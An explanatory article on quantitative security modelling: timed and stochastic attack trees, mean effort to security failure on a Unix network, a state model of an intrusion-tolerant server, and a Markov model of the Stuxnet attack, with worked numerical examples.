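# Timed and stochastic attack trees: computing how long an attack takes, what it costs and whether defenders respond in time

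## What an attack tree with time adds

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways in which someone could break into a computer, rob a building or steal a file. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the analyst splits it into smaller and smaller subgoals until every branch ends in a basic attack step, a single action that needs no further explanation. Branches join at gates. An AND gate requires all of its children, and an OR gate requires only one.

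Attack trees grew out of reliability engineering, where engineers draw similar trees to trace how machinery fails. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* dates the first security version to 1991, when Weiss drew the ways to gain administrator rights on a Unix machine. Salter and colleagues introduced the name in 1998, though most writers credit the cryptographer Bruce Schneier.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses a safe as its example. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for it to be installed badly. Once every basic attack step has a price, the cheapest attack can be computed from the bottom up. An AND gate costs the sum of its children, and an OR gate costs as much as its cheapest child. In this example, the cheapest attack without special equipment was a $20,000 bribe to the person who knew the combination. If the owner paid that person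 enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would cost $60,000, presumably to hire thugs instead.

Three basic attack steps are enough to show how this works. Suppose an attacker wants a confidential file from a company's server, and suppose these invented figures:

| Basic attack step | Cost | Duration | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a password | $500 | 2 days | 60% |
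| Steal a login token | $200 | 4 days | 50% |
| Copy the file | $100 | 1 day | 90% |

If the server requires both the password and the token, an AND gate joins the two thefts. The attack costs $800 and succeeds 27% of the time, provided the steps succeed or fail independently. If the server accepts either one, the gate becomes an OR. The cheapest attack is then stealing the token, which costs $300, while the attack most likely to succeed is stealing the password, which works 54% of the time.

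Without the duration column, an analyst can find out whether an attack is possible, what the cheapest one costs and which is most likely to work. But the security team also wants to know whether the file will be gone by Friday, and whether they will notice in time to stop it. Schneier opened his article by insisting that "security" means little until you ask "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" Costs and skills help answer the first question, but only durations help answer the second. A patent application that Schneier filed in December 1996 already listed time, cost and probability as possible values for a node.

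### Order, and what a gate means

Durations are of little use without the order of the steps, which the early theory left out. In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk gave the diagrams a precise mathematical meaning by treating each attack as a multiset, an unordered collection in which a step may occur more than once. One of their attacks on a building consists of "steal key" and "open door", and readers have to infer that the key comes first. Leaving out the order doesn't affect the total cost, since a sum is the same in any order. Mauw and Oostdijk left ordered attacks to later work.

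Schneier's own trees already relied on order. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond 2014*, point to one in which an ordinary AND joins getting access to a hard drive and reading a file on it. Some researchers concluded that every AND implies a sequence. Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015), in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, instead formally defined a separate gate, the sequential AND, which needs all of its children in a fixed order. In their example, an attacker can take over a file server by gaining an ordinary user's privileges and then exploiting a flaw on the machine itself, or by exploiting two flaws in the login software in either order.

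Steps under a plain AND gate can run in parallel, so the gate takes as long as its slowest child, whereas a sequential AND adds up its children's durations. On the server that requires both a password and a token, the two thefts take two and four days, so the attacker has both after four days and needs a fifth to copy the file. Putting all three steps under one plain AND would give four days, because it would wrongly allow the attacker to copy the file before logging in. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2021) observe in *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* that the choice of gate makes no difference to cost, probability or skill. They calculate the duration of a bank robbery in which the robbers break in, open the safe and escape, in that order. Cutting the safe open gives 1.00 + 0.67 + 0.20 = 1.87 time units. Finding the key (0.50) while getting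 the combination from an employee (1.00) gives 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.20 = 2.20, since only the slower of those two steps counts.

Even with the gates defined, the same attack tree can yield two answers, depending on whether a step needed twice must be performed twice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga describe a tree that requires step *a* before *b* and also *b* before *c*, with durations of 2, 3 and 4. If the attacker performs *b* once, the three steps run one after another and take 9. If each sequence needs its own *b*, the two sequences run in parallel and take 7. Costs can be ambiguous in the same way. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a door, and who can forge a badge for either. The cheapest attack costs $100 if one forged badge opens both, and $110 if it does not.

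Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, think the problem is more fundamental. They examined plain AND/OR trees and found no settled view of what a node represents. In published trees it may be an action, a state of affairs or even an object, and one tree has a leaf labelled "Database". It is also unclear whether the children of an AND gate are parts of a larger event or its causes. They add in passing that sequential gates make the ambiguity worse. This matters in practice for timed trees because an analyst can assign a duration to an action but hardly to a database.

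Mantel and Probst (2019) had earlier called the charge of ambiguity unjustified, arguing that several papers had already supplied formal definitions. Once an analyst chooses one of those definitions, the arithmetic is fixed. But a reader can't work out from the definitions which one the analyst had in mind, and this causes the gap between 7 and 9.

### Durations that vary

The time it takes to obtain a password varies, so Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues, in *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks*, give each basic attack step a probability distribution instead of a single duration. They describe it by its cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(t), which is the probability that the step is complete by time *t*. If time is measured in days and F(2) = 0.63 for obtaining a password, the attacker has a 63% chance of having it within two days.

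The simplest choice is the exponential distribution, whose CDF is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

The rate λ is one divided by the mean duration. A theft that takes two days on average has a rate of 0.5 per day, and the formula gives a 39% chance of success within one day, 63% within two and 86% within four.

Under this formula, an attacker who has failed for ten days has the same 39% chance of succeeding within the next day as one who started this morning. The chance that the attacker is still at work after *s* days is e^(−λs), and after *s* + *t* days it is e^(−λ(s+t)). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that an attacker still at work after *s* days will still be at work *t* days later. The result is e^(−λt), which does not depend on *s*. Mathematicians call this lack of memory. It describes random guessing among a vast number of passwords fairly well, because past failures rule out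 almost nothing, but it poorly describes copying a file of known size over a steady connection, where an attacker who is halfway through has half the wait left.

When each leaf has a probability distribution over its completion time, the gates combine those distributions. Suppose getting the password takes two days on average and getting the token takes four, with both times exponentially distributed and independent. By day two, the attacker has the password with probability 63% and the token with probability 39%. The probability of having both, as an AND gate requires, is the product of the two, 25%, and the probability of having at least one, which is enough for an OR gate, is 78%. The calculation for a sequential AND is longer because it has to cover every way of dividing the available time between the steps.

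Arnold and colleagues' OR gate assumes that the attacker works on every alternative at once and stops when the first succeeds, which can overstate the attacker's speed. The durations in the bank robbery are averages of distributions that Arnold and colleagues had used. Robbers who cut at the safe while also hunting for the key and the combination need 1.71 time units on average, compared with 1.87 for the quicker route alone.

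A continuous-time Markov chain can represent such a tree as a set of states. The chain moves from state to state after exponentially distributed waits, so its future depends only on its present state and not on how long it has been there. The server that demands both password and token needs five states: nothing stolen, password only, token only, both, and file copied. The chain leaves the first state at a rate of 0.5 per day for the password and 0.25 for the token. The combined rate is 0.75, so the first theft succeeds after 1.33 days on average, and two times in three it is the password. If copying takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one day, the chain reaches its last state after 5.7 days on average. This is longer than the five days found with fixed durations because the attacker must wait for whichever theft turns out slower. The time to reach the last state has a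 phase-type distribution, a kind that can approximate practically any other distribution of delays.

### Clocks and model checkers

A timed automaton suits steps with firm limits on their duration. *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (Arcile and André, 2022) defines it as a state machine with clocks that all run at the same speed. A condition on an edge, called a guard, determines when the machine may take that edge. A condition on a location, called an invariant, forces the machine to leave before the condition stops holding. If copying takes between 20 and 28 hours, a clock *x* starts at zero when copying begins, the edge to "copied" has the guard x ≥ 20, and the location "copying" has the invariant x ≤ 28. The automaton doesn't specify which durations within that range are more likely. Priced timed automata also add up the cost of moves and waiting.

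A model checker is a program that takes such a model and a precise question, such as whether the attacker can reach "copied" within five days, and works through every state the model can reach. When the answer is yes, it usually returns a run that shows how. One of Arcile and André's examples has two clocks, *x* and *y*. The machine may loop back to its starting location whenever *x* is 2 or 3, which resets *x*, and it can reach one of its other locations only when *y* is 5 and *x* is 0. It can get there by waiting two units, looping, waiting three more, looping again and leaving at once, but it can't get there without looping. A person can work this out from a small diagram, but not from one with thousands of states.

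An exhaustive check may have to cover a very large number of states. Twenty steps that an attacker can take in any order already produce more than a million combinations of done and not done. Checkers reduce this number by merging states whose differences don't affect the answer, or they estimate the answer from many random simulations instead of checking every state.

### Chance and choice

The methods treat two kinds of unknown differently. An analyst can't know exactly how long a particular password theft will take, but can put a probability distribution on it. Whether to go after the password or the token is the attacker's choice, which may depend on the defences in place. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes such choices as "unquantified and controllable or adversarial". The model leaves them open, and the checker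 computes the best or worst result over all the ways of making them. *Probabilistic timed automata* (2010), a set of ESSLLI summer-school lecture slides, uses the term "adversary" for a rule that makes these choices based on what has happened so far. Other authors call it a scheduler.

Suppose an attacker must commit to one of two methods. A scripted attack takes exactly three days, while a guessing attack takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of two days. With a two-day deadline, guessing works 63% of the time and the script never does. With a three-day deadline, guessing works 78% of the time and the script always does. An analyst who treats the choice as a coin toss would report a 32% risk at two days, half the true figure for an attacker who knows the deadline. However, a curve showing the highest probability at each deadline combines the results of different attackers,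 and no single attacker could match it at every deadline.

The result also depends on what the attacker may know when choosing. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (D'Argenio, Gerhold and colleagues, 2017) examines how much power different classes of scheduler have. This question does not arise in a continuous-time Markov chain, because the analyst has already made all the choices for the attacker. A plain timed automaton leaves choices open but has no probabilities. Other models, such as Markov decision processes, include both open choices and probabilities.

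### What the calculations produce

Most studies of timed attacks compute one of three results. One is the time-to-compromise curve, which is the CDF for the whole tree. For the server that requires both password and token, with the exponential durations above, the probability of compromise is 12% by day two, 54% by day five and 88% by day ten.

A cost-against-deadline curve shows the lowest cost of an attack that finishes by each deadline. For the server that accepts either a password or a token, with the fixed durations in the table, the fastest attack takes three days. If the deadline is at least three days but less than five, the cheapest attack is the password route, at $600. With five days or more, the attacker needs only $300. Looking up the lowest cost and the shortest time separately would wrongly suggest that a $300 attack can finish in three days.

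The remaining result is the probability that the attacker finishes before the defenders respond. According to Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for intruders, is interested in the gap between the duration of the fastest viable attack and its own average response time. That gap is easy to compute but can mislead. Suppose the response time, counted from the attacker's first action, is exponentially distributed with an average of five days. The defenders are faster on average than an attack that averages 5.7 days, but the attacker still finishes first 40% of the time.

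A developer that holds the weights of a large AI model has good reason to want this probability. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a full copy and enough computing power can run the model. The files are very large, so sending them out of a building over a limited connection may take hours or days. Defenders can cut the connection during that time, but they have no way to get the copy back once the transfer is complete.

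## Mean effort to security failure: a Unix network and an intrusion-tolerant server

Reliability engineers were predicting when machines would fail well before anyone tried to predict how long a computer would withstand an attacker. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether the same mathematics would work for both. The usual measure of security at the time was the Orange Book, a US Department of Defense standard that ranked systems largely by their built-in safeguards. Better safeguards presumably made break-ins rarer, but nobody could say by how much, or even be sure that a higher-ranked system was harder to break into in practice. A reliability figure, by contrast, describes how a system performs in use, such as the probability that it will run for a year without failing.

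Most of the vocabulary carries over easily. A security breach corresponds to a failure, and a vulnerability to a fault. The inputs a program receives in ordinary use correspond to everything users and attackers might do to the system, including bribing its staff.

Time is harder to carry over from reliability to security. A system that nobody attacks may run for decades without a breach, however weak it is. Attackers can also practise on another copy of the software, which uses none of the target's running time, and whether a bribe works depends on its size, not on how long anyone waits. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with effort, which they meant to cover money, elapsed time, skill and experience. Their equivalent of a CDF is F(*e*), the probability that a breach has happened by the time the attacker has spent effort *e*.

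System owners still want to know the risk per year, which requires a second model of how fast attackers expend effort. Littlewood and colleagues left that model out, partly because the data were hard to get. They also thought it more natural to treat resistance to a given amount of effort as a property of the system that doesn't depend on how many attackers there are or how hard they work.

### Doubts about the analogy

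The main argument against the analogy with reliability is that attackers can invent new methods. A reliability engineer can in principle list every input that a program might receive, but an attacker may succeed by doing something nobody had listed. Littlewood and colleagues took this objection seriously but did not reject the analogy, concluding that its details needed more caution than its principle. An owner who meets an unforeseen attack is in much the same position as one who meets an unforeseen accident, and engineers already use probability for accidents.

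The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate. With effort in place of time, the hazard rate is the chance of a breach per unit of effort, given that none has happened yet. In a real attack, this rate might fall because attackers try their most promising ideas first, or rise because they learn from failure. For example, someone guessing among 1,000 equally likely passwords without repeating any has a 1 in 1,000 chance on the first guess and a 1 in 100 chance after 900 failures. If the two tendencies roughly cancel out, the exponential is a fair approximation. Littlewood and colleagues didn't know whether they do and proposed experiments with "tame" attackers to find out. Later researchers did measure intrusion times. Littlewood and colleagues also doubted the exponential's implication that unlimited effort always succeeds.

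A constant hazard rate also implies that if attackers work independently and at the same rate, only their total effort matters. A hundred people who work for a day each are then as dangerous as one person who works for a hundred days. This may be close to the truth for password guessing, but it is much less plausible for an attack that depends on months of studying one network.

### The privilege graph

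Researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, built tools to calculate mean effort for working Unix systems. *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche, 1996) starts from a privilege graph. Each node is a set of privileges, such as everything one user is allowed to do. An arc from X to Y means that someone with X's privileges can obtain Y's.

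Some arcs represent security flaws, such as a password that appears in a dictionary. Others come from useful features. For example, a Unix user can list colleagues in a file named .rhosts to let them use the account without its password. If Ann lists Bob and Bob lists Carol, Carol can reach Ann's account through Bob's, even if Ann would not have trusted her. Other arcs represent ordinary group membership and take no effort.

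The analyst then marks the attacker's starting node and the target. In the LAAS work, the attacker is usually an "insider", someone with the minimal privileges of any registered user, and the most important target is root, the account that bypasses all access controls. Each path from the starting node to the target is like a sequential AND gate, and several paths are like an OR gate above those sequences. An analyst normally draws an attack tree by hand, working down from the goal, whereas a program can build a privilege graph by scanning the machines.

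Dacier and colleagues compare the graph to a maze of rooms with transparent, locked doors. The attacker can see into neighbouring rooms but has no map of the maze, remembers every room visited, and can work on several locks at once. They assume the attacker doesn't know the layout because drawing the whole graph would require every privilege in it, and someone with all those privileges would not need the graph.

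### Calculating the mean effort

Every arc has a rate λ, and the effort its attack needs is exponentially distributed with mean 1/λ. The attacker's progress is then a continuous-time Markov chain in which effort takes the place of time. The target is an absorbing state, which the chain never leaves.

Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, call the expected effort before the chain reaches the target the mean effort to security failure, or METF. If the rates are per day instead of per unit of effort, the same calculation gives the mean time to absorption. It uses two formulas:

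E_k = 1 / (sum of the rates out of state *k*)

METF_k = E_k + Σ P_ki × METF_i, where P_ki = λ_ki × E_k

E_k is the average effort spent in state *k*, and P_ki is the probability that the chain moves from *k* to state *i*. The mean effort to failure from state *k* is E_k plus the average of the mean efforts from the possible next states, weighted by P_ki.

An example graph has three nodes: an insider, a colleague and root. At first the only arc runs from the insider to root, with a rate of 0.1, so the mean effort is 10 units. Then the colleague carelessly makes a home directory writable by everyone. The insider can now obtain the colleague's privileges at a rate of 0.1, and from there reach root at a rate of only 0.01.

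The insider now has two arcs to try, with a combined rate of 0.2, so the first success takes 5 units on average. The two arcs are equally likely to succeed first. If the direct arc does, the attack is over; otherwise, the result depends on what the attacker does next.

Ortalo and colleagues' "memoryless" attacker considers only the attacks available from the newest node. This attacker abandons the direct arc and needs another 100 units on average to get from the colleague to root. The mean effort is

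5 + 0.5 × 100 = 55.

The "total memory" attacker keeps every unused option open. After obtaining the colleague's privileges, this attacker can still try the direct arc as well as the new one, at a combined rate of 0.11, and so needs another 9.1 units on average. The mean effort is

5 + 0.5 × 9.1 = 9.5.

The colleague's mistake lowers the mean effort from 10 to 9.5 for an attacker with total memory, but raises it to 55 for a memoryless one. By the memoryless measure, the extra vulnerability makes the system more than five times as secure. Ortalo and colleagues prove that the memoryless figure is never lower than the total-memory figure. They admit that its rise in cases like this may be unrealistic, though they had no data on which kind of attacker is more common.

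The total-memory figure adds rates together, which requires the strong assumption that each unit of effort counts in full towards every open attack. This is reasonable when the clock measures time and the attacks are traps, such as booby-trapped programs waiting for different users to run them, but not when two tasks compete for the same person's attention. An insider who worked on one arc at a time would need 10 units for the first success instead of 5. The same assumption explains the odd result that an attacker who doesn't know the layout needs 9.5 units, while one who knows it and follows the shortest path needs 10.

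The assumption also matters in Dacier and colleagues' larger example, where rates are per week. Most of its attacks depend on how often a victim runs a program that someone else owns, which may be hourly or only once a year. An insider's direct attack on user F takes a week on average, but the calculated mean time is only 0.31 weeks, or about two days, because there is a faster route through five other nodes. Another attacker, user E, can set several slow traps at once and reach F in about two weeks on average, although every single path between them takes more than four. Someone checking one path at a time would miss how quick the combined attack is.

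Dacier and colleagues proposed calculating effort and time separately. Planting a booby-trapped program takes little work but may take months to succeed, while a sophisticated exploit may take a lot of work and then succeed immediately. A defender deciding how often to check for planted programs could not see that difference in a single combined score.

### Thirteen months on a Unix network

Ortalo and colleagues tested the method on a network of more than a hundred workstations, with roughly 700 users sharing one file system. From June 1995 to the end of July 1996, their tools produced 385 privilege graphs, one per day. The tools looked for 13 common kinds of vulnerability, including guessable passwords, badly protected startup files and .rhosts entries. COPS, an existing security checker, did much of the scanning, and a cracking program tested the passwords against a dictionary.

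The researchers observed the network without asking anyone to fix its weaknesses, since it held no critical information and many of the weaknesses were convenient for its users. They calculated the effort an insider would need to reach two targets, root and the group of system administrators. For the administrators' group, they removed the arcs leading directly from root, because otherwise every successful attack on root would also have counted as a successful attack on the group.

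The rates were rough. Each attack received one of four values, from 0.1 for the easiest to 0.0001 for the hardest, and the researchers called their assignments "rather arbitrary". They were interested in whether the measures moved sensibly when something changed. These are some of the changes they recorded:

| Date | Change | Target | Number of paths | Memoryless METF | Total-memory METF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
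| 18 June 1995 | A user's home directory becomes writable by everyone | Root | +2 | −3% | −13% |
| 24 August 1995 | One user gives nearly 600 others a means of attack | Administrators | +3,445 | +108% | Not computable |
| 18 October 1995 | A user's .rhosts file becomes writable | Root | +2 | −8% | −27% |
| 18 October 1995 | The same change | Administrators | +1 | +13% | −5% |
| 21 March 1996 | Several direct attacks on root open to everyone, among other changes | Root | 0 | −98% | −98% |
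| 30 May 1996 | Most direct attacks on root disabled | Root | −22 | +292% | +740% |

The change of 18 October is a real example of the problem in the three-node graph. A single writable file made the administrators' group easier to reach according to the total-memory measure but harder according to the memoryless one. The August change was worse, because one user's mistake opened thousands of new routes. The memoryless measure more than doubled because the simulated attacker was now likely to take a long one.

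Ortalo and colleagues preferred the total-memory measure, which moved in the expected direction every time a single new weakness appeared. However, it took a lot of computation, because it needs a state for every combination of privileges the attacker might have collected, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as paths multiply. For the administrators' group, the measure could not be calculated for most of the experiment, including the days when the number of paths suddenly jumped and a reliable figure would have been most useful. The memoryless measure was much easier to calculate, but the researchers advised administrators to investigate any significant change in it, upward or downward.

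Simpler measures did worse. The length of the shortest path changed only three times in 13 months across both targets. The number of paths changed constantly, often for trivial reasons. A newly guessable password on 17 June added two paths to root but left both effort measures almost unchanged. The change of 21 March cut the effort by 98% without changing the number of paths. Counting vulnerabilities by severity was also misleading, since a severe flaw matters little if it isn't on a path to the target.

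Ortalo and colleagues said they could not validate the effort figures directly, since real attacks were too rare to compare with the calculations and hired attackers might not behave like real ones. The experiment showed that the tools could run daily on a large network and pick out the changes that deserved attention. But it is weak evidence that the total-memory measure describes real attackers, because the formula guarantees that a new path lowers the mean effort, however attackers behave.

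The percentage changes are more reliable than the absolute figures. If every rate were ten times too high, every mean effort would be ten times too low, but the percentages would stay the same. They would be wrong if the researchers had misjudged some kinds of attack more than others, which is likely because they had only four levels to choose from. Monitoring continued after this first report, and the journal version, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (1999), covers nearly two years.

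### A server built to survive intrusions

In the LAAS calculations, the defenders do nothing during an attack, and the calculation stops as soon as the attacker reaches the target. SITAR, a research project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, needed a model that also covered detection and recovery. Its aim was to keep network services running during an intrusion, even when they were built from ordinary commercial software. Goseva-Popstojanova, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Characterizing Intrusion Tolerant Systems Using a State Transition Model*, describe such a system with nine states:

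| State | What is happening |
|---|---|
| Good | The system is working and is not open to the attack |
| Vulnerable | The attacker has found a way in but has not yet exploited it |
| Active attack | The attacker is exploiting the weakness |
| Masked compromise | Spare components hide the effects, so the service continues without errors |
| Undetected compromise | The defences have missed the attack |
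| Triage | The system has detected the attack and is trying to recover or limit the damage |
| Graceful degradation | Only essential services are running |
| Fail-secure | The system has shut down to protect its data |
| Failed | The defences have failed, and the system raises an alarm |

One example is a flaw in Microsoft's IIS 4.0 web server. The server came with a sample page, showcode.asp, meant to display only the source code of other samples. The page checked that the requested address contained the right folder name but didn't check for "..", which means "go up one folder". Anyone with a web browser could therefore read text files elsewhere on the server, including any customer records and credit card numbers stored there.

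In the model, a request that uses this trick moves the server from good to vulnerable. A filter that looks for ".." can move it back. Otherwise an active attack begins, and the server may enter undetected compromise or, if its defences detect the attack, triage. Deleting the sample page returns the server to the good state and prevents the same attack from working again.

The right response depends on what needs protecting. Reducing the server to essential services makes sense against an attack meant to overload it, but shutting it down is better if credit card numbers are leaking. The same diagram covers both cases because it describes the effects of an attack and leaves out the technical details. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues argue that it can therefore also cover unknown attacks if their effects resemble those of known ones.

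### Waits of any shape

In *A method for modeling and quantifying the security attributes of intrusion tolerant systems*, Madan, Goševa-Popstojanova and colleagues (2004) turned this diagram into a semi-Markov process. The next state in such a process depends only on the present one, as in a Markov chain, but the time spent in each state can have any distribution.

Exponential waiting times would be a poor choice for many of these states. For example, the expected time left to restore a server from its backups falls as the restoration proceeds. A phase-type distribution can allow for this by splitting the restoration into several exponential stages, but Nicol, Sanders and Trivedi (2004) point out in *Model-Based Evaluation* that this usually produces a very large number of states. A semi-Markov process avoids this by keeping the nine states.

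For long-run averages and mean times, only the mean of each wait matters. The calculation begins with the embedded chain, which is the sequence of states without the time spent in them. The following figures are invented for illustration, and a cycle runs from one arrival in the good state to the next:

| State | Next state | Mean stay (days) | Visits per cycle | Days per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
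| Good | Vulnerable | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Vulnerable | Good 60%, active attack 40% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Active attack | Masked 30%, undetected 20%, triage 50% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Masked compromise | Good | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Undetected compromise | Good | 10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Triage | Good 20%, degraded 40%, fail-secure 30%, failed 10% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Graceful degradation | Good | 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
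| Fail-secure | Good | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Failed | Good | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The average number of visits to each state per cycle is found by multiplying probabilities along the routes to it. The system becomes vulnerable once per cycle, and 40% of the time this leads to an active attack. Of these attacks, 20% go undetected, so the system enters the undetected compromise state 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 times per cycle on average. Multiplying each state's visits by its mean stay gives the days spent there per cycle, which total 23.5 across all states.

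Availability is the share of time that users can rely on the service. If the undetected, fail-secure and failed states all count as unavailable, the system loses 0.92 days in every 23.5, so its availability is 96.1%.

For the mean time to security failure, those same three states become absorbing, so the process stops when it reaches any of them. This happens in 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 16% of cycles, so the first failure comes in the 6.25th cycle on average. The process spends an average of 22.58 days per cycle in the other six states, so the mean time to security failure is 141 days. Half of these first failures are undetected compromises.

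Two improvements can raise availability equally but affect the mean time to security failure differently. If the defenders discover hidden compromises in five days instead of ten, availability rises to 97.7%, but the mean time to security failure remains 141 days because the first compromise is no less likely. If they instead halve the share of attacks that go undetected, from 20% to 10%, and the newly detected attacks go to triage, availability again rises to 97.7%, and the mean time to security failure rises to 166 days.

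The right measure for stolen data is the time until the first disclosure, not the long-run average, because restoring the server doesn't restore the secrecy of a file that somebody has already copied. *Dependability and Security Models* (Trivedi, Kim and colleagues, 2009) defines the steady-state confidentiality of a server with the showcode.asp flaw as the share of time it spends outside the failed and undetected states, which is 96.3% in the example. If those states are treated as absorbing, the mean time to the first disclosure is 226 days.

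### Where the numbers come from

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues took their case studies from Bugtraq, a public source of vulnerability reports. Those reports can show that a route through the diagram exists, but not how often attackers take it or how long the system stays in each state. Even the small example above needs nine mean waits and a set of probabilities for each of the three states with more than one exit. The owner's records could supply some of these, such as the time staff take to restore a server. The share of attacks that go undetected is much harder to estimate, because nobody noticed those attacks.

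Madan and Trivedi (2004), in *Security modeling and quantification*, used sensitivity analysis to measure how much input errors affect the result. In their example, lengthening the average wait in the good state from 20 days to 40 nearly doubles the mean time to security failure, from 141 days to 266. Doubling the average length of triage adds less than a day. An analyst with limited time should therefore start by finding out how often the server becomes vulnerable. Sensitivity analysis can't show which inputs are wrong, and it doesn't test whether the diagram is right. The probabilities also stay fixed, although a capable attacker might change tactics after being caught.

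In 2004, Nicol and colleagues expected most models of this kind to be more useful for gaining insight and comparing designs than for stating precisely how secure a particular system is. They were still looking for ways to obtain the inputs, and the only way they knew to validate the models was to collect data, slowly, on attackers and on systems intended to be secure. On that view, the rise from 141 to 166 days is more useful than either number, provided that the rise persists under reasonable changes to the inputs.

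### What later tree models kept

Timed attack trees kept the rates and the absorbing final state. With Arnold and colleagues' OR gate, the attacker can still work on every alternative at once, as the total-memory attacker could.

Timed and stochastic attack trees mostly replace effort as a single quantity with separate values for time and money on each basic attack step, so an analyst can find the cheapest attack that meets a deadline. A price in dollars and a duration in days are also easier to estimate than a rate per unit of effort. But this change loses part of what Littlewood and colleagues wanted to capture. Skill and experience now have to affect the result through the durations, costs and probabilities, so a tree with one set of figures describes one kind of attacker.

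The attacker was also no longer assumed to be ignorant of the layout. To pick the cheapest route through a whole tree, an attacker needs to know the whole tree, an assumption that Ortalo and colleagues had rejected for the shortest path. It is easier to justify in a worst-case calculation, where the defenders want to know how badly things could go if the attacker knew the layout well.

In the three-node graph, the memoryless attacker needs 55 units of effort on average, but few attackers need close to that amount. Half reach root directly and need only 5 units on average, while the other half average 105. The full CDF shows that 46% have root within 10 units, an effort that someone who saw only the average could easily consider safe. Work on intrusion-tolerant systems also came to rely less on averages. *Quantitative Security Evaluation of Intrusion Tolerant Systems with Markovian Arrivals*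 derives a transform that contains the entire distribution of the time to security failure.

Basic timed trees also left out recovery. The SITAR diagram has a route back to the good state from every kind of compromise, and Madan and Trivedi extended the privilege graph to include the system's responses. In a basic timed tree, a completed step stays completed. If a server requires both a password and a token, and the company changes its passwords every week, a stolen password may stop working before the thief obtains the token. The tree would still treat that step as complete and overstate the risk.

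## The Stuxnet tree as a Markov chain

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iranian uranium enrichment plants by reprogramming the industrial controllers that ran their motors. Arnold and colleagues used it to test a basic timed tree. They calculated how likely the worm was to have reached its goal by each day of the attack, and which step delayed it most.

Most of the attack was waiting. The control network presumably had no connection to the internet, so the worm spread through office computers until somebody carried it across on a USB drive or a maintenance laptop. Once inside, it searched for particular Siemens controllers, monitored them for weeks, and then made the motors alternate between high and low speeds while the operators' screens looked normal.

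Arnold and colleagues adapted their tree from one that Bouissou, Kriaa and Pietre-Cambacedes built to assess risks to industrial sites (*Modeling the Stuxnet attack with BDMP*, 2012). A BDMP, or Boolean logic driven Markov process, is an older way of adding time to a tree.

### Trees with triggers

Engineers at EDF, the French electricity company, invented BDMPs to study the reliability of nuclear plants and substations. *Beyond attack trees* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010) adapted them to attacks. Each leaf is a small Markov process that can be idle or active. A trigger, drawn as a dashed arrow, activates the leaves at its head once the event at its tail has happened.

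Their example is an attack on a server that accepts connections by telephone. The attacker first dials numbers automatically until the server's modem answers, which takes 28 hours. This triggers three attempts at once: guessing the password by brute force (2.8 hours), tricking someone into revealing it (55 hours), and looking for a software flaw (2.8 hours). Finding a flaw triggers an attempt to exploit it, which takes another 2.8 hours. All these times are means of exponential distributions.

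The whole attack takes just under 30 hours on average and has a 55% chance of succeeding within a day. Finding the modem takes nearly all of that time. Even if the password were impossible to guess by brute force, the average would only rise to 33 hours.

BDMP software reduces computation by ignoring events that no longer matter, such as finding a flaw after the attacker has already logged in with a guessed password. Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou show that ignoring such events doesn't change the probability of success, provided that completed steps stay completed. It can also make the number of attack sequences grow linearly rather than exponentially with the number of leaves.

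Some things in an attack take no time but may still go wrong. BDMPs therefore also have instantaneous leaves, which either happen or fail to happen, with a fixed probability, at the moment of activation. Kriaa (2016), in *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*, gives the values for Stuxnet. The worm could get from a USB drive onto a computer through either of two Windows flaws, each with a 50% chance of working. It had a 70% chance of finding administrator rights there, and otherwise tried two more flaws at 50% each. About fifteen further checks and installation steps each had a 99% chance. Multiplying these gives

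0.75 × 0.925 × 0.86 ≈ 0.60.

In Kriaa's model, the attack's probability of success levels off at 60% after about six months, because the worm may find the wrong software or no controller at all.

Kriaa compared the six months with the worm's known history. Stuxnet had existed for at least a year before its discovery, which is the same order of magnitude, and Kriaa attributed the difference partly to choosing rather high rates. The comparison only weakly supports the model, because the date of discovery is poor evidence of when the worm first broke a centrifuge.

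Arnold and colleagues left out the leaves with fixed probabilities and kept 14 leaves with durations. They also turned the trigger into a sequential AND gate.

### From leaves to matrices

In Arnold and colleagues' trees, the duration of every leaf has an acyclic phase-type distribution, whose Markov chain can never return to a state it has left. The simplest case is the exponential distribution, which has a single wait. An Erlang distribution, written erl(*k*, λ), describes the total of *k* consecutive exponential waits, each with rate λ, so its mean is *k*/λ. Adding phases while keeping the mean the same makes the duration less variable, and with enough phases it can come close to a fixed delay.

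If an analyst has records of how long a step took in the past, the program G-FIT can fit a mixture of Erlang distributions to them. If the analyst has only an expert's guess at the mean, Arnold and colleagues recommend the exponential distribution because it is the most random distribution with that mean.

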